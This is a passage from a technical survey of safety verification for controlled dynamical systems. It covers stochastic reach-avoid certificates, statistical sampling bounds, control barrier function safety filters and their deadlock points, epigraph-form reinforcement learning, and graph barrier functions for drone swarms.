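With larger networks, every condition except the one in the top row passed the 80% test. On a polynomial system with strong noise, the top-row condition failed even for a success probability of 15%, while a polynomial certificate with the discounted condition proved a probability of 65%. The neural search found no certificate for that system.

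These success probabilities are low for safety work. In the linear example, the noise is so small that every run reaches the goal within two steps, so the true probability is 100%. The comparison helps identify which conditions are too strict, but it doesn't show that any of them can certify 99%. All the systems were two-dimensional, and none had a neural controller.

Cao and colleagues left open whether a discounted certificate must exist when the claim is true for a set of starts. Each start might need its own λ, and these values could approach 1. Xue and Ong (2026), in *Converse Barrier Certificates for Set-Based Stochastic Reach-Avoid Verification*, proved that a single λ is enough if the initial set is closed and bounded, the safe and goal sets are open, f is continuous in the state, and the true probability exceeds p at every start. The certificate is the expected value of λ^τ itself,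 which may have jumps.

A month later, *Sufficient and Necessary Continuous Barrier-like Conditions for Discrete-Time Stochastic Reach-Avoid Verification* (Xue, 2026) showed that continuous and even polynomial certificates exist for a related condition on bounded safe sets. The result requires noise that spreads the next state in every direction, so it doesn't cover the pendulum-like system above, whose noise affects the velocity but not the next position. Many models of vehicles in wind have the same structure.

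Reinforcement learning also estimates the expected value of λ^τ when it rewards reaching the goal and discounts later rewards. Abate, Contro and colleagues (2026) prove in *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* that, with suitable rewards, such value functions yield certificates for tasks that a controller completes with probability one. Their experiments used small grid worlds and computed the values exactly. A learned value function is approximate, so it would still need checking.

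In *Training with Hard Constraints*, Kong, Escobar and colleagues (2026) used certified training to learn a neural controller and its certificate together in continuous time. They certified a success probability of at least 95% for four noisy systems with two or three state variables. The hardest, a tilt-rotor aircraft moving from near-hover to forward flight, took 23 hours. Every simulated run succeeded, so the true probability is probably well above 95%.

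### Probabilistic regions of attraction

If the noise fades to zero at the equilibrium, runs can still converge. Su, De Sterck and Liu (2025), in *Verifying Probabilistic Regions of Attraction with Neural Lyapunov Functions for Stochastic Systems*, define the *p-region of attraction* as all starts from which runs converge with probability at least p. If V is positive and falls on average everywhere in the set V < c except at the equilibrium, a run from x₀ stays in the set and converges with probability at least

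1 − V(x₀)/c.

If the set also contains no obstacle, this is a probabilistic version of the stable-while-avoid claim. The guarantee weakens toward the edge of the set. For a probability of 90%, the system must start in a state where V ≤ 0.1c. With a quadratic V, these states make up 10% of the set in two dimensions but only a millionth in twelve.

Su and colleagues tested the method on a Van der Pol oscillator with noise proportional to the state. Using dReal, they verified the quadratic function

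V = 2.24x₁² − 1.56x₁x₂ + 1.46x₂²

up to c = 2.315. From (0.5, 0), the oscillator therefore converges with probability at least 76%, but from (1, 0) the bound is only 3%. A neural function W, trained on a stochastic version of Zubov's equation, extended the verified region beyond both this ellipse and a sum-of-squares result. As in the deterministic proofs, the quadratic V takes over near the equilibrium, here once the run enters the smaller set V ≤ c₁. Multiplying the two probabilities gives

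(1 − W(x₀)/β)(1 − c₁/c),

where β is the level up to which they verified W.

Noise can also help a system converge. More than 10% of 10,000 simulated runs of a noisy oscillator converged from a point outside the noise-free oscillator's region of attraction. That percentage is an estimate, unlike the verified bounds.

### What 3,000 clean runs show

Suppose a controller completes 3,000 independent runs without a failure. If its failure probability were 0.1%, this would happen with probability 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. The failure probability is therefore below about 0.1% with 95% confidence. A bound of one in a million at the same confidence would require about three million runs without a failure.

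The calculation needs no equations for the plant and works in any number of dimensions, but it covers only runs with the same duration and the same distribution of starts and disturbances as the tests. Suppose the drone starts at random places in a room 8 metres square and crashes only when it starts on a patch 18 centimetres square. That patch is 0.05% of the floor, and there is a 22% chance that 3,000 random starts all miss it. The bound of 0.1% is correct for random starts, but a drone that always starts from a charging station on that patch crashes every time. A supermartingale bound holds for each start in the initial set.

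The runs must also be independent, so 3,000 snapshots from 30 flights don't count as 3,000 runs. If engineers retrain the controller after a failure, they need new runs.

### Checking a learned certificate on random states

The same formula applies to states instead of runs. Binny, Anand and colleagues (2025), in *Safe and Stable Neural Network Dynamical Systems for Robot Motion Planning*, trained networks to imitate demonstrated robot motions, together with a Lyapunov function and a barrier certificate. They then drew fresh random states and gave each a score, the largest violation of any certificate condition there. *Conformal prediction* turns the ranked scores into a bound on the score of a new random state. If none of N states violates a condition, the conditions hold on at least a share 1 − ε of the workspace with confidence 1 − δ, provided that

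(1 − ε)^N ≤ δ.

Binny and colleagues report that both the share and the confidence are at least 99% on eight two-dimensional handwriting shapes and one three-dimensional motion, each with an obstacle. By this formula, 459 samples without a violation are enough to reach 99% for both. A robot arm also drew the learned shapes.

The 99% figure is a share of states, not of runs. The condition that stops runs from crossing to the unsafe side applies only in a thin band around the surface B = 0. If the band fills 1% of the workspace, the condition could fail throughout the band without contradicting the result. The paper calls navigation from its safe set "formally guaranteed", a stronger claim than the samples support. Elsewhere it describes its stability guarantees as statistical and local, and notes that the region of attraction is unknown.

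Kong and colleagues applied both kinds of check to the same family of noisy systems. In their *scenario* method, the samples also determine the weights in the certificate's last layer. The required number of samples therefore grows with the number of those weights, though not with the number of state variables. The confidence is 1 − 10⁻⁹:

| State variables | Time, bounds over the whole region | Time, one million samples | Largest share of the region that may violate the conditions |
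|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14 s | 92 s | 0.013% |
| 3 | 11 min | 93 s | 0.013% |
| 4 | 1.2 h | 31 s | 0.0056% |
| 5 | 32 h | 31 s | 0.0056% |
| 10 | – | 94 s | 0.013% |

For the ten-dimensional system, the certificate gives a success probability of 99.9994%, but only if its conditions also hold in the unchecked 0.013% of the region. That unchecked part could still be wide, since a ten-dimensional box with 41% of the region's width along every coordinate has the same volume. Checking the samples did reveal real faults, since none of the networks passed before the last layer was refitted.

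### When to prefer these to a worst-case proof

A supermartingale is often the only way to prove a useful guarantee when the noise is unbounded. If the noise is small and bounded and the system has few dimensions, a worst-case proof is usually better, as the linear example shows.

If the dynamics are unknown, engineers can sample runs from the real system or from a simulator whose equations they can't inspect. Certificates are also possible, and *k-Inductive Neural Barrier Certificates for Unknown Nonlinear Dynamics* (2026) adapts the loop of guesses and counterexamples to use data instead of a known model. In high dimensions, sampling may be the only practical check. *Sample Efficient Certification of Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (2025) derives how many samples are needed for systematic coverage, which can take a very large number of points, and for random sampling, which only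 bounds the risk of a violation.

A supermartingale proof depends on the assumed noise distribution, and the versions above treat the noise at each step as independent. But real wind often blows from one direction for minutes at a time. An engineer can model the steady part of the wind as a bounded worst-case disturbance and only the gusts as random. V must then satisfy its expected-value condition for every steady wind within the bound.

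## Enforcing avoidance in training and at run time

An engineer who can't prove a network safe can still correct its output during operation, or train it so that it seldom needs correcting. A separate theorem for the correction step covers collision avoidance, but not whether the system reaches its target.

### The nearest safe input

Suppose the input enters the plant's equation linearly, dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u, where f is now the motion without any input. Let h be a control barrier function (CBF), nonnegative on the safe set. At each instant the network proposes π(x), and the safety filter finds the input u that

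minimises |u − π(x)|²
subject to ∇h(x) · (f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −αh(x).

This is a *quadratic program*, which an onboard computer can solve many times a second. If π(x) already satisfies the constraint, the filter leaves it unchanged. Otherwise, with one constraint and no limits on u, the filter adds the smallest multiple of g(x)ᵀ∇h(x) needed to satisfy the constraint. For the drone, f = 0, g is the identity, and ∇h points straight away from the pillar. The filter therefore reduces the drone's speed toward the pillar without changing its sideways motion.

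The number α > 0 sets how early the filter acts. Suppose the drone with π(x) = −x is at (3, 0), behind the pillar, and h = |x − c|² − 0.25 as before, where c is the pillar's centre. The network outputs a velocity of 3 metres per second toward the pillar. With α = 1, the filter allows only 0.375 metres per second. With α = 10, it would allow 3.75, so it doesn't intervene until the drone is about 36 centimetres from the surface. The drone never touches the pillar in either case.

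This guarantee requires a valid CBF and a program that stays solvable. With several obstacles, the program can be unsolvable even when each h is valid, because there may be no input that satisfies all the constraints at once. *A Unified Stability Analysis of Safety-Critical Control using Multiple Control Barrier Functions* (2025) derives sufficient conditions for a solution to exist when there are several unsafe sets, even if they overlap.

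### What limited thrust and steering change

A real quadrotor cannot change its velocity instantly. If the input is an acceleration and h depends only on position, u does not appear in dh/dt at all, so the constraint above has no hold on it. Rahmadiansah (2026), in *Barrier-Based Safety Filtering for Quadrotor Flight in Cluttered Environments Under Acceleration Limits*, uses the standard remedy, a *high-order* barrier. It defines

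ψ = dh/dt + α₁h

and requires dψ/dt ≥ −α₂ψ, which does contain the acceleration. If h and ψ both start at or above zero, ψ stays there, and so does h. The extra condition on ψ rules out starts that are clear of the obstacle but approach it too fast.

In simulations with circular obstacles, the quadrotor came up to 1.6 metres closer than the required clearance when its controller was unfiltered. With the filter, it kept the required clearance with at most a millimetre to spare. The theorem behind this result assumes the program stays solvable throughout the flight, but limited acceleration can make it unsolvable.

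*How to Train Your Neural Control Barrier Function* (So, Serlin and colleagues, 2023) gives the simplest example. A vehicle is p metres from a wall, moves with velocity v (negative toward the wall), and can accelerate or brake at no more than 1 metre per second squared. A natural rule is v ≥ −αp, which makes the vehicle slow down as it gets closer. With α = 1, the rule lets a vehicle 8 metres away approach at 8 metres per second, although it needs 32 metres to stop. According to the paper, the rule is valid only for α = 0, which forbids any approach. That is true if distances are unlimited, but if p never exceeds 4 metres, α = 0.5 also works.

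Steering limits have the same effect. A car that cannot turn tightly enough may be unable to avoid a pillar ahead, even though an h that measures only distance still classifies its state as safe. When the program then has no solution, the software must brake, pick an input arbitrarily or loosen a constraint, and the theorem no longer applies.

### Adding progress as a soft constraint

A filter leaves progress to the network. A second design adds a control Lyapunov function (CLF) V to the program, so that the program itself pulls the system toward the target. Dawson and colleagues give this form, written here with the sign of h used above:

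minimise |u|² + kr
subject to ∇V · (f + gu) + cV ≤ r,
∇h · (f + gu) ≥ −αh, and r ≥ 0.

The variable r is a *slack*. When r = 0, V falls at a rate of at least cV. When r is positive, V may fall more slowly, stay constant or rise. The slack is necessary because the two constraints can conflict, as they do for V = |x|² at (2.5, 0), on the far side of the pillar. With c = 1, the program returns u = 0 and r = 6.25 there, and V stays at 6.25 forever.

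Since V no longer has to decrease, the Lyapunov proof no longer holds, and the system can be unstable even without an obstacle. For the unstable plant dx/dt = x + u with V = x² and k = 0.5, the program penalizes slack less than control effort. It returns u = −0.5x, and the system drifts away from its target. A larger k fixes this case but not the one behind the pillar.

### Halted behind the pillar

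When the filtered drone starts at (3, 0) with α = 1, the constraint is active throughout, so h = 0.75e^(−t). After five seconds the drone is half a centimetre from the pillar, and it keeps approaching (2.5, 0) without passing it. The drone therefore stays safe but never reaches its goal.

A drone that starts slightly to one side does get past. Let θ be its angle around the pillar, measured from the far side. On the surface, the filter leaves only the sideways part of −x, which gives

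dθ/dt = 4 sin θ.

The point (2.5, 0) is a saddle, and the drone approaches it only if it starts directly behind the pillar. A small offset grows tenfold every 0.6 seconds, so the drone soon flies around the pillar to its target.

A different nominal controller turns the same point into a trap. Suppose the network corrects sideways errors six times as strongly, with π(x) = (−x₁, −6x₂). Without the pillar, this controller also converges from everywhere. With the filter, the motion on the surface becomes

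dθ/dt = (4 − 5 cos θ) sin θ,

which pushes the drone back toward θ = 0 from up to 37 degrees on either side. If α is large, so that the filter acts only close to the pillar, every drone that starts at x₁ = 3 within about 1.1 metres of the axis gets stuck at (2.5, 0). Random test flights would find this fault quickly, unlike the single line of bad starts in the first case.

Mestres, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters*, describe such points in general. A filter creates them only on the edge of the safe set. For a plant like the drone, they lie where the nominal velocity points straight into the obstacle. If every stuck point around a bounded obstacle in the plane is either a saddle or attracting, there is exactly one more saddle than there are attracting points. The first controller has one saddle, and the second has two, at (2.4, 0.3) and (2.4, −0.3),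 with an attracting point between them.

The stuck points don't depend on α or on which valid h describes the safe set, so retuning the filter cannot remove them. Mestres and colleagues also found two behaviours worse than halting: in three dimensions, a filtered run can circle on an obstacle's surface forever, and for some plants with fewer inputs than states, filtered runs diverge to infinity.

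Adding the CLF constraint doesn't by itself prevent attracting stuck points. Reis, Aguiar and Tabuada (2020), in *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria*, showed that the combined program can create them even for a linear plant with one convex obstacle. According to Mestres and colleagues, such programs can also create them in the interior of the safe set, away from any obstacle.

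### What the remedies guarantee

Reis and colleagues modified the program to avoid points on the edge of the safe set where the system gets stuck. *On the Undesired Equilibria Induced by Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs* (2021) locates all the equilibria of the combined program and shows how to choose its parameter so that the unwanted ones disappear or lie close to the target. If the controller is continuous, neither method can bring a drone to its target from every safe starting point around a pillar, because the pillar leaves a hole in the space.

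Changing the nominal controller can at least eliminate attracting stuck points. In the example above, any sideways gain below 5 turns the attracting point back into a saddle. *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (2026) finds such changes automatically by training the nominal controller with the filter in place. Before training, a round obstacle had an attracting stuck point where runs from a whole region of starting points ended. After training, all simulated runs from a circle around the obstacle reached the target. The pattern of these runs suggests that one unstable stuck point remains, which is the best possible result for a linear nominal controller.

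Convergence from every safe starting state requires a discontinuous decision, such as the one made by the switching controller of Berkane and colleagues, whose proof covers a point mass. Stopping is sometimes the right outcome. In *Neural Control Barrier Functions for Safe Navigation* (2024), a robot in a hallway received a constant command to accelerate forward. A learned filter, running 20 times a second, steered it around several obstacles and stopped it in front of the last one. This kept the robot safe, but it would count as a failure if the robot had to reach a destination.

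### Learning a barrier that respects the limits

For a vehicle with many states and limited inputs, nobody can write a good h by hand. Earlier methods trained a network to satisfy the CBF condition at sampled states and to be nonnegative on a set of states presumed safe. So and colleagues object that someone has to guess this set. If the guess includes states from which a crash is already unavoidable, no valid h exists. If it leaves out too many safe states, the network learns a needlessly small safe set.

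Their alternative starts from any controller π that respects the input limits. Let q(x) be positive in the unsafe set and at most zero elsewhere, and let Q(x) be the largest value of q along the run from x under π. Q cannot rise along that run, because the run from a later state is part of the run from an earlier one. The input from π therefore always satisfies the barrier condition for h = −Q, for any α.

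For the vehicle facing the wall, q = −p and π brakes as hard as possible. From 8 metres at 3 metres per second, the vehicle stops after 4.5 metres, so h = 3.5. From the same distance at 5 metres per second, it would need 12.5 metres to stop, so h = −4.5. During an approach, h = p − v²/2, and the boundary h = 0 is exactly the physical limit of braking.

A worse π gives a smaller safe set, but the filter built from it produces a controller at least as good as π. For this reason, So and colleagues use the filtered controller as the next π and repeat. For a vehicle like the one above, two rounds recovered nearly the whole true safe set. They also tested the method on a simulated F-16 fighter with 16 state variables and on two real quadcopters.

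The theorem applies to the exact Q, which the network only approximates. The theorem also assumes that Q has a gradient, but Q is a maximum over time and may lack one at some states. Training uses a discounted version of Q that doesn't satisfy the barrier condition until the discount has been phased out.

Errors of this kind can be serious. *Patching Approximately Safe Value Functions Leveraging Local Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2023) describes a learned barrier for a quadcopter with only four states that left many filtered runs unsafe. The paper repairs the barrier with a local reachability computation.

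Derajić (2026), in *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation*, defines the learned h as the distance to the nearest obstacle minus a nonnegative correction, and the network supplies only the correction. However badly the network is trained, h is therefore never positive inside an obstacle that the robot has detected. The network can still misjudge how much room the robot needs to stop or turn, so Derajić calls the learned functions barrier candidates. They cover systems with up to 13 states, and some were tested on physical ground and aerial robots.

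When obstacles move, their behaviour is also uncertain. In *Sequential Neural Barriers for Scalable Dynamic Obstacle Avoidance*, Yu, Hirayama and colleagues (2023) trained barriers around two pedestrians and then drove a small car among six pedestrians. They say they use the CBF conditions to lower the collision rate, not to prove that collisions cannot happen.

### A learned filter at racing speed

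In *Neural Integral Control Barrier Functions for Agile Collision Avoidance* (November 2026), Vamsi, Zinage and colleagues learned the plant model, the nominal controller and the barrier from data. Their filter treats the current input as part of the state and sets how fast the input changes. This *integral* form works even when the input does not enter the dynamics linearly, as with a car whose tyres can lose grip.

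To train their barrier, they simulate 22 emergency braking and steering manoeuvres over 1.5 seconds from each sampled state and label the state safe if at least one avoids a collision. The learned unsafe region nearly matches the obstacle at 1 metre per second, but extends about 1.5 metres farther in the direction of approach at 5 metres per second. Among states outside the obstacle, the share labelled unsafe rises from 0.34% at speeds below 1 metre per second to 4.37% at speeds above 4 metres per second.

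The program treats the actuator limits as hard constraints and adds slack to the barrier constraints. Vamsi and colleagues prove that it then always has a solution and that the actuators never exceed their limits. Because of the slack, avoidance would not be guaranteed even if the learned barrier were perfect.

They tested the filter on a simulated racing car with six state variables, on 200 track layouts that they hadn't used for tuning. The planner in the table chooses its inputs by simulating 50 random futures. The hand-written filter uses a simpler car model without tyre slip. These are the results at 4 metres per second:

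| Controller | Finished | Crashed or left the track | Stalled | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner alone | 168 | 12 | 20 | 0 |
| Planner with hand-written filter | 55 | 70 | 18 | 57 |
| Planner with learned filter | 169 | 0 | 31 | 0 |
| Imitation network with learned filter | 155 | 1 | 44 | 0 |

The learned filter eliminated the 12 unsafe runs, but stalls rose by 11 and finishes by only one. Stalling is far better than crashing, but the car still fails to complete the task. At 3.5 metres per second, where the planner alone was unsafe only once, the filter reduced finishes from 172 to 166. The hand-written filter made the planner much more dangerous because the filter's barrier was valid for a different car.

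Zero failures in 200 runs is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of up to about 1.5% on similar layouts. The result also depends on speed. At 6 metres per second, the front tyres lose grip, the barrier's response to steering reverses sign, and the filter steers the car into the wall. Vamsi and colleagues list this friction limit, deadlock in front of obstacles, and hardware tests as open problems.

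On a simpler benchmark, they compared their filter with SABLAS, an older method that trains the controller and filter together and merely penalises inputs beyond the limits. Their filter always respected the input limits, against 53.38% for SABLAS, but it reached the goal in 71% of runs against 89%. (The paper describes the 53.38% as a share of 100 episodes, which cannot be right as stated.)

### Training one controller for both tasks

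Filters correct an existing controller. The other approach is to train for stability and avoidance together. In 2021 Dawson, Qin, Gao and Fan did this with robust neural Lyapunov-barrier functions. They trained a network to be a Lyapunov function with a sublevel set that excludes every unsafe state, and to keep both properties when the plant's parameters vary.

*Solving Stabilize-Avoid Optimal Control via Epigraph Form and Deep Reinforcement Learning* (So and Fan, 2023) identifies two weaknesses in that approach. First, training needs samples from the set of states where safety is still possible, and that set is usually unknown. Second, training can lower the loss by flattening V near the goal instead of correcting it, because dividing V by 1,000 also divides every violation by 1,000.

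They pose the task as an optimisation problem instead. Let ℓ(x) be a cost that is zero in the goal set and positive elsewhere, and let q be positive in the unsafe set as before. The controller should

minimise Σ ℓ(xₖ) subject to q(xₖ) ≤ 0 at every step k.

If the total cost is finite, ℓ must shrink to zero along the run, which under mild conditions means the run converges to the goal set. The usual way to handle the constraint is to add λ times the violations to the cost and raise λ until the violations stop. If some starting states lead to a violation whatever the controller does, the violations never stop, λ keeps growing, and training becomes unstable.

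The *epigraph form* replaces λ with a cost budget z. It looks for the smallest z for which some controller achieves

max{ maxₖ q(xₖ), Σ ℓ(xₖ) − z } ≤ 0.

The first term is the worst intrusion into an obstacle and the second is the overspend. For a given z, the controller makes the larger of the two as small as possible. Suppose the drone has three options, with later costs discounted so that even hovering forever has a finite total:

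| Option | Worst q | Total cost | Value at z = 3 | Value at z = 4 | Value at z = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fly through the pillar | 0.5 | 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Fly around it | −0.2 | 4 | 1 | 0 | −0.2 |
| Hover far away | −2 | 12 | 9 | 8 | −2 |

At z = 3 the best option is to hit the pillar, and its positive value shows that the budget is too small. At z = 4 the best option is the detour, with a value of exactly zero. At z = 20 the best option is to hover far away, because the budget is so large that only distance from the pillar matters. The smallest sufficient budget therefore gives the right behaviour.

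So and Fan use reinforcement learning to train a controller π(x, z) over many random values of a budget z. Each step's cost is subtracted from the budget, so zₖ₊₁ = zₖ − ℓ(xₖ). They then use bisection to find the smallest sufficient z for many sampled states, and train a second network to predict it from x. Because z is only added or subtracted, it doesn't magnify the training signal as λ does.

They tested the method, called EFPPO, on two toy systems, a one-legged hopping robot and an F-16 with 17 state variables. The F-16 had to settle between 50 and 150 feet above the ground in a corridor 400 feet wide. Each cell gives the percentage of simulated runs that stayed safe, then the percentage that were in the goal set for the last 50 steps:

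| System | Fixed penalty, λ = 1 | Fixed penalty, λ = 10 | Adjusted λ | Lyapunov-barrier network | EFPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double integrator | 61 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 96 / 18 | 100 / 100 |
| Point in a plane | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 100 |
| Hopper | 68 / 66 | 4 / 9 | 72 / 9 | – | 83 / 84 |
| F-16 | 66 / 74 | 0 / 9 | 83 / 1 | – | 82 / 84 |

These are measured rates, and the method doesn't prove that any particular run is safe or converges. So and Fan leave open whether even a perfect solution of the constrained problem always stabilises the system, and they note that reinforcement learning gives no useful guarantee of finding one. They also don't report how many runs were both safe and settled. For the F-16, that share could be anywhere from 67% to 82%, given the two rates. Success may have been impossible for any controller from some starting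 states, so some of the remaining failures may not be due to EFPPO.

The 70-fold gain in the F-16's settling rate that So and Fan emphasise is relative to a method that almost never settled. Compared with the simple penalty at λ = 1, EFPPO's settling rate is 10 percentage points higher and its safety rate is 17 points higher. That is still a clear improvement, and EFPPO needs no search for the right λ. As expected from the toy example, the F-16 with a fixed budget of 1.8 was safe in 86% of runs but settled in only 2%.

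### Successors to the epigraph method

EFPPO needs a simulator, and it ignores model errors. *EpiFlow* (2026) addresses the first limitation by learning an epigraph value function from recorded data. It discounts future safety violations to make the learning equations well behaved. A discounted violation still counts as a violation, but distant ones become small. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a collision 200 steps ahead shrinks to 13% of its original size, and a slightly inaccurate network could miss it.

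*Solving Reach- and Stabilize-Avoid Problems Using Discounted Reachability* (2025) defines a value function that assumes the worst allowed disturbance. *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (2026) assumes random disturbances and seeks the minimum-cost controller that meets a probabilistic reach-while-avoid requirement. It notes that RC-PPO, a 2024 method by So and colleagues for minimum-cost reach-while-avoid control, works only for deterministic systems.

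The epigraph form has spread to other tasks. *Epigraph Form Reinforcement Learning-based Safe Trajectory Tracking Control* (2026) applies it to connected cars that must follow a path. *Safe Continuous-time Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph Form* (2026) extends it to several agents in continuous time and tests whether the form helps by replacing it with an ordinary collision penalty. With the penalty, the value network's predictions were so far off that they had to be divided by 20 to fit on the same plot, and the agents' actions became unstable. The paper attributes this to the sudden jump in value between runs that just miss an obstacle and runs that just hit it, which is hard for a network to fit.

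## Safety theorems for many agents

A team of drones is a single closed loop whose state lists the states of all the drones, so every certificate described so far applies to it in principle. The difficulty is the size of that state. If each of 1,024 drones has four state variables, two for position and two for velocity, the team has 4,096. Halving the range of every variable once would give a verifier about 10¹²³³ boxes to check. The number of pairs that could collide also grows, from 28 for eight drones to 523,776 for 1,024.

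Theorems for large teams avoid the joint problem because a drone can only hit something close to it. Each theorem states a condition that involves only a drone's surroundings and shows that the team is safe if every drone satisfies it.

### A barrier for each pair

For two drones of radius r at positions pᵢ and pⱼ, the usual control barrier function (CBF) is

hᵢⱼ = |pᵢ − pⱼ|² − (2r)²,

which is nonnegative as long as they don't overlap. If the drones set their velocities directly, the CBF condition is

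2(pᵢ − pⱼ) · (uᵢ − uⱼ) ≥ −αhᵢⱼ.

The safety condition for a pair of drones contains both drones' inputs, so neither drone can enforce it alone. A central computer can combine the conditions for all pairs and obstacles into one quadratic program and solve it for the whole team, as a safety filter does for one system. *The Robotarium* (2016) describes a robot testbed that outside researchers operate remotely. At each moment, such conditions define a convex, flat-sided set of safe commands, and the testbed keeps users' commands inside that set.

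Without a central computer, each drone can take on half of the condition:

2(pᵢ − pⱼ) · uᵢ ≥ −½αhᵢⱼ and 2(pⱼ − pᵢ) · uⱼ ≥ −½αhᵢⱼ.

The two halves add up to the original condition. An obstacle such as a pillar cannot act to avoid a collision, so the drone has to satisfy the whole condition by itself.

The equal split is safe but more restrictive than necessary. Suppose two drones with a radius of 0.25 metres are 1 metre apart, so that h = 0.75, and α = 1. They may approach each other at a combined speed of up to 0.375 metres per second. Under the equal split, each may contribute only half of that, even if the other is hovering. In *Distributed Safe Navigation of Multi-Agent Systems using Control Barrier Function-Based Controllers*, Mestres, Nieto-Granda and Cortés (2024) let neighbouring drones adjust their shares. They add zᵢ − zⱼ to one drone's share and zⱼ − zᵢ to the other's, so the total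 does not change, and the drones update these numbers by exchanging messages. The condition holds throughout, and the inputs approach the solution of the team-wide program. The proof assumes that this program has a solution at every state.

That assumption is harmless for drones that set their velocities directly and have not collided, because hovering satisfies every condition. It is no longer harmless when acceleration is limited. Wang, Ames and Egerstedt (2016), in *Safety Barrier Certificates for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems*, designed pairwise barriers for mixed teams with acceleration limits and tested them on four wheeled robots. In a crowd, however, a state can be safe for each pair considered alone even though the group as a whole has no way to avoid a collision.

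Imagine three drones, each 1 metre wide, in a corridor too narrow for them to pass each other. The middle one hovers, with a gap of half a metre between it and each of the others. The outer two fly toward it at 1.4 metres per second, and all three can accelerate or brake at 1 metre per second squared.

- The left and middle drones could avoid each other if the left one braked and the middle one accelerated away. They would use up 0.49 of the 0.5 metres between them.
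- The right and middle drones could do the same in mirror image.
- The two outer drones, if the middle one weren't there, could both brake and use up 1.96 of the 2 metres between them.

But the middle drone cannot accelerate in both directions. The outer drones need 1.96 metres to stop and have only 1 metre of free space between them, so a collision is certain. No set of pairwise conditions that all three pairs satisfy can prevent it.

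### A barrier for a whole neighbourhood

A barrier that depends on all of a drone's neighbours at once could exclude the corridor state. Such a function is hard to write by hand, so researchers trained neural networks to serve as barriers. In *Learning Safe Multi-Agent Control with Decentralized Neural Barrier Certificates* (2021), Qin and colleagues trained a barrier and a controller together, with each agent using only local information.

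Zhang, Garg and Fan (2023), in *Neural Graph Control Barrier Functions Guided Distributed Collision-avoidance Multi-agent Control*, objected that the earlier barrier does not distinguish teammates from obstacles. An agent that treats everything as an obstacle is too cautious, and one that treats a pillar as a teammate leaves part of the avoiding to the pillar. They also objected that the training estimates dh/dt from h at two successive moments, because this estimate can be wrong if a neighbour arrives or leaves in between.

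Their alternative represents the scene as a graph. The nodes are the agents and the points where the beams of each agent's LiDAR, a laser range sensor, hit an obstacle. Each node is labelled as an agent or a hit point. Each agent has an edge to every node it detects within a sensing radius R. A *graph neural network* applies the same weights to every edge and combines the results, so it accepts any number of neighbours. However, the theorem in that paper covered only a team of fixed size.

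A year later, Zhang, So and colleagues (2024), in *GCBF+*, removed that restriction with a new definition of the *graph control barrier function* (GCBF). For agent i, let Nᵢ be a list of the agent itself and the nodes nearest to it, up to a total of M. The number M is large enough that more nodes could not fit within distance R without a collision. A GCBF is a continuously differentiable function h of the states on this list, the same function for every agent, that satisfies

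Σⱼ ∂h/∂xⱼ · (f(xⱼ) + g(xⱼ)uⱼ) ≥ −α(h).

The sum runs over the nodes in Nᵢ and equals dh/dt, so it includes the motion of both agent i and its neighbours. Each agent's input comes from a policy that depends only on that agent's own list. Removing a node at distance R or more must leave the value of h unchanged, and the gradient of h with respect to that node's state must be zero.

Without this last requirement, h could jump whenever a neighbour came into range. A hand-written function shows how to meet it. For drones with a radius of 0.25 metres and a sensing radius of 2 metres, let

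h = 0.87 − Σ (1 − d²/4)²,

where the sum runs over all neighbours within 2 metres and d is the distance to each. A neighbour at 1 metre contributes 0.56 and one at 1.9 metres contributes 0.01. At 2 metres both the contribution and its slope are zero. If h ≥ 0, no single contribution exceeds 0.87, so every neighbour is at least 0.51 metres away and nothing touches. The function is also conservative in a crowd, since two neighbours at 1 metre already make h negative.

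### The theorem for teams of any size

Suppose h is a GCBF, and the team cannot be in a collision when h ≥ 0 for every agent. Then a team of any size that starts with h ≥ 0 for every agent never has a collision, provided the inputs satisfy the derivative condition and have no infinitely steep slopes. The proof by Zhang and colleagues goes roughly as follows:

1. As long as nobody collides, no more than M nodes fit within distance R. Nodes can therefore join or leave an agent's list only at distance R.
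2. A node at that distance has no influence on h or its gradient, so h changes smoothly along a run even when the list changes.
3. Between two changes, the condition dh/dt ≥ −α(h) stops h from becoming negative, as it does for a single system.
4. Because h is continuous at each change, the next interval also starts with h ≥ 0, and the argument repeats.
5. This applies to all agents at once, so h stays nonnegative for every agent and nobody collides.

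The argument does not depend on the size of the team, so a function that is valid for both small and large crowds needs only one proof, whether the team has 100 agents or 1,000.

### Do the assumptions hold?

The derivative condition contains the neighbours' inputs, so it can fail if a neighbour doesn't follow the shared policy. *Deep Equivariant Multi-Agent Control Barrier Functions* (Bousias, Lindemann and Pappas, 2025), which builds rotations and other symmetries into the networks, also relies on all robots having the same policy. The theorem doesn't cover a drone that has a failed motor or belongs to somebody else. It also doesn't cover moving obstacles, because a LiDAR point in the graph has a position but no velocity.

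Both papers also assume that the sensing radius R is large enough for the agents to react in time. In the tests of GCBF+, R is 0.5 and each agent has a radius of 0.05. If these are metres and each agent is a drone that can brake at 1 metre per second squared, two drones that meet head-on first detect each other with 0.4 metres of free space between them. Each has to stop within 0.2 metres, so neither can safely fly faster than 0.63 metres per second. The barrier also has to rule out higher speeds before the drones detect each other, since a neighbour at distance R has no influence on it.

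The theorem also gives weaker support for avoiding obstacles than for avoiding collisions between drones. Step 1 of the proof assumes that nodes move continuously, which is true of drones but not of LiDAR points. When a beam slides off the edge of a pillar, the point where it hits jumps to whatever is behind the pillar or disappears. This can happen well within the sensing radius, where the point influences h, so h may jump too. Obstacles can also fall between beams. With the 32 beams used in the two-dimensional tests, the gap between neighbouring beams at the edge of the range is about 0.1, the width of a drone.

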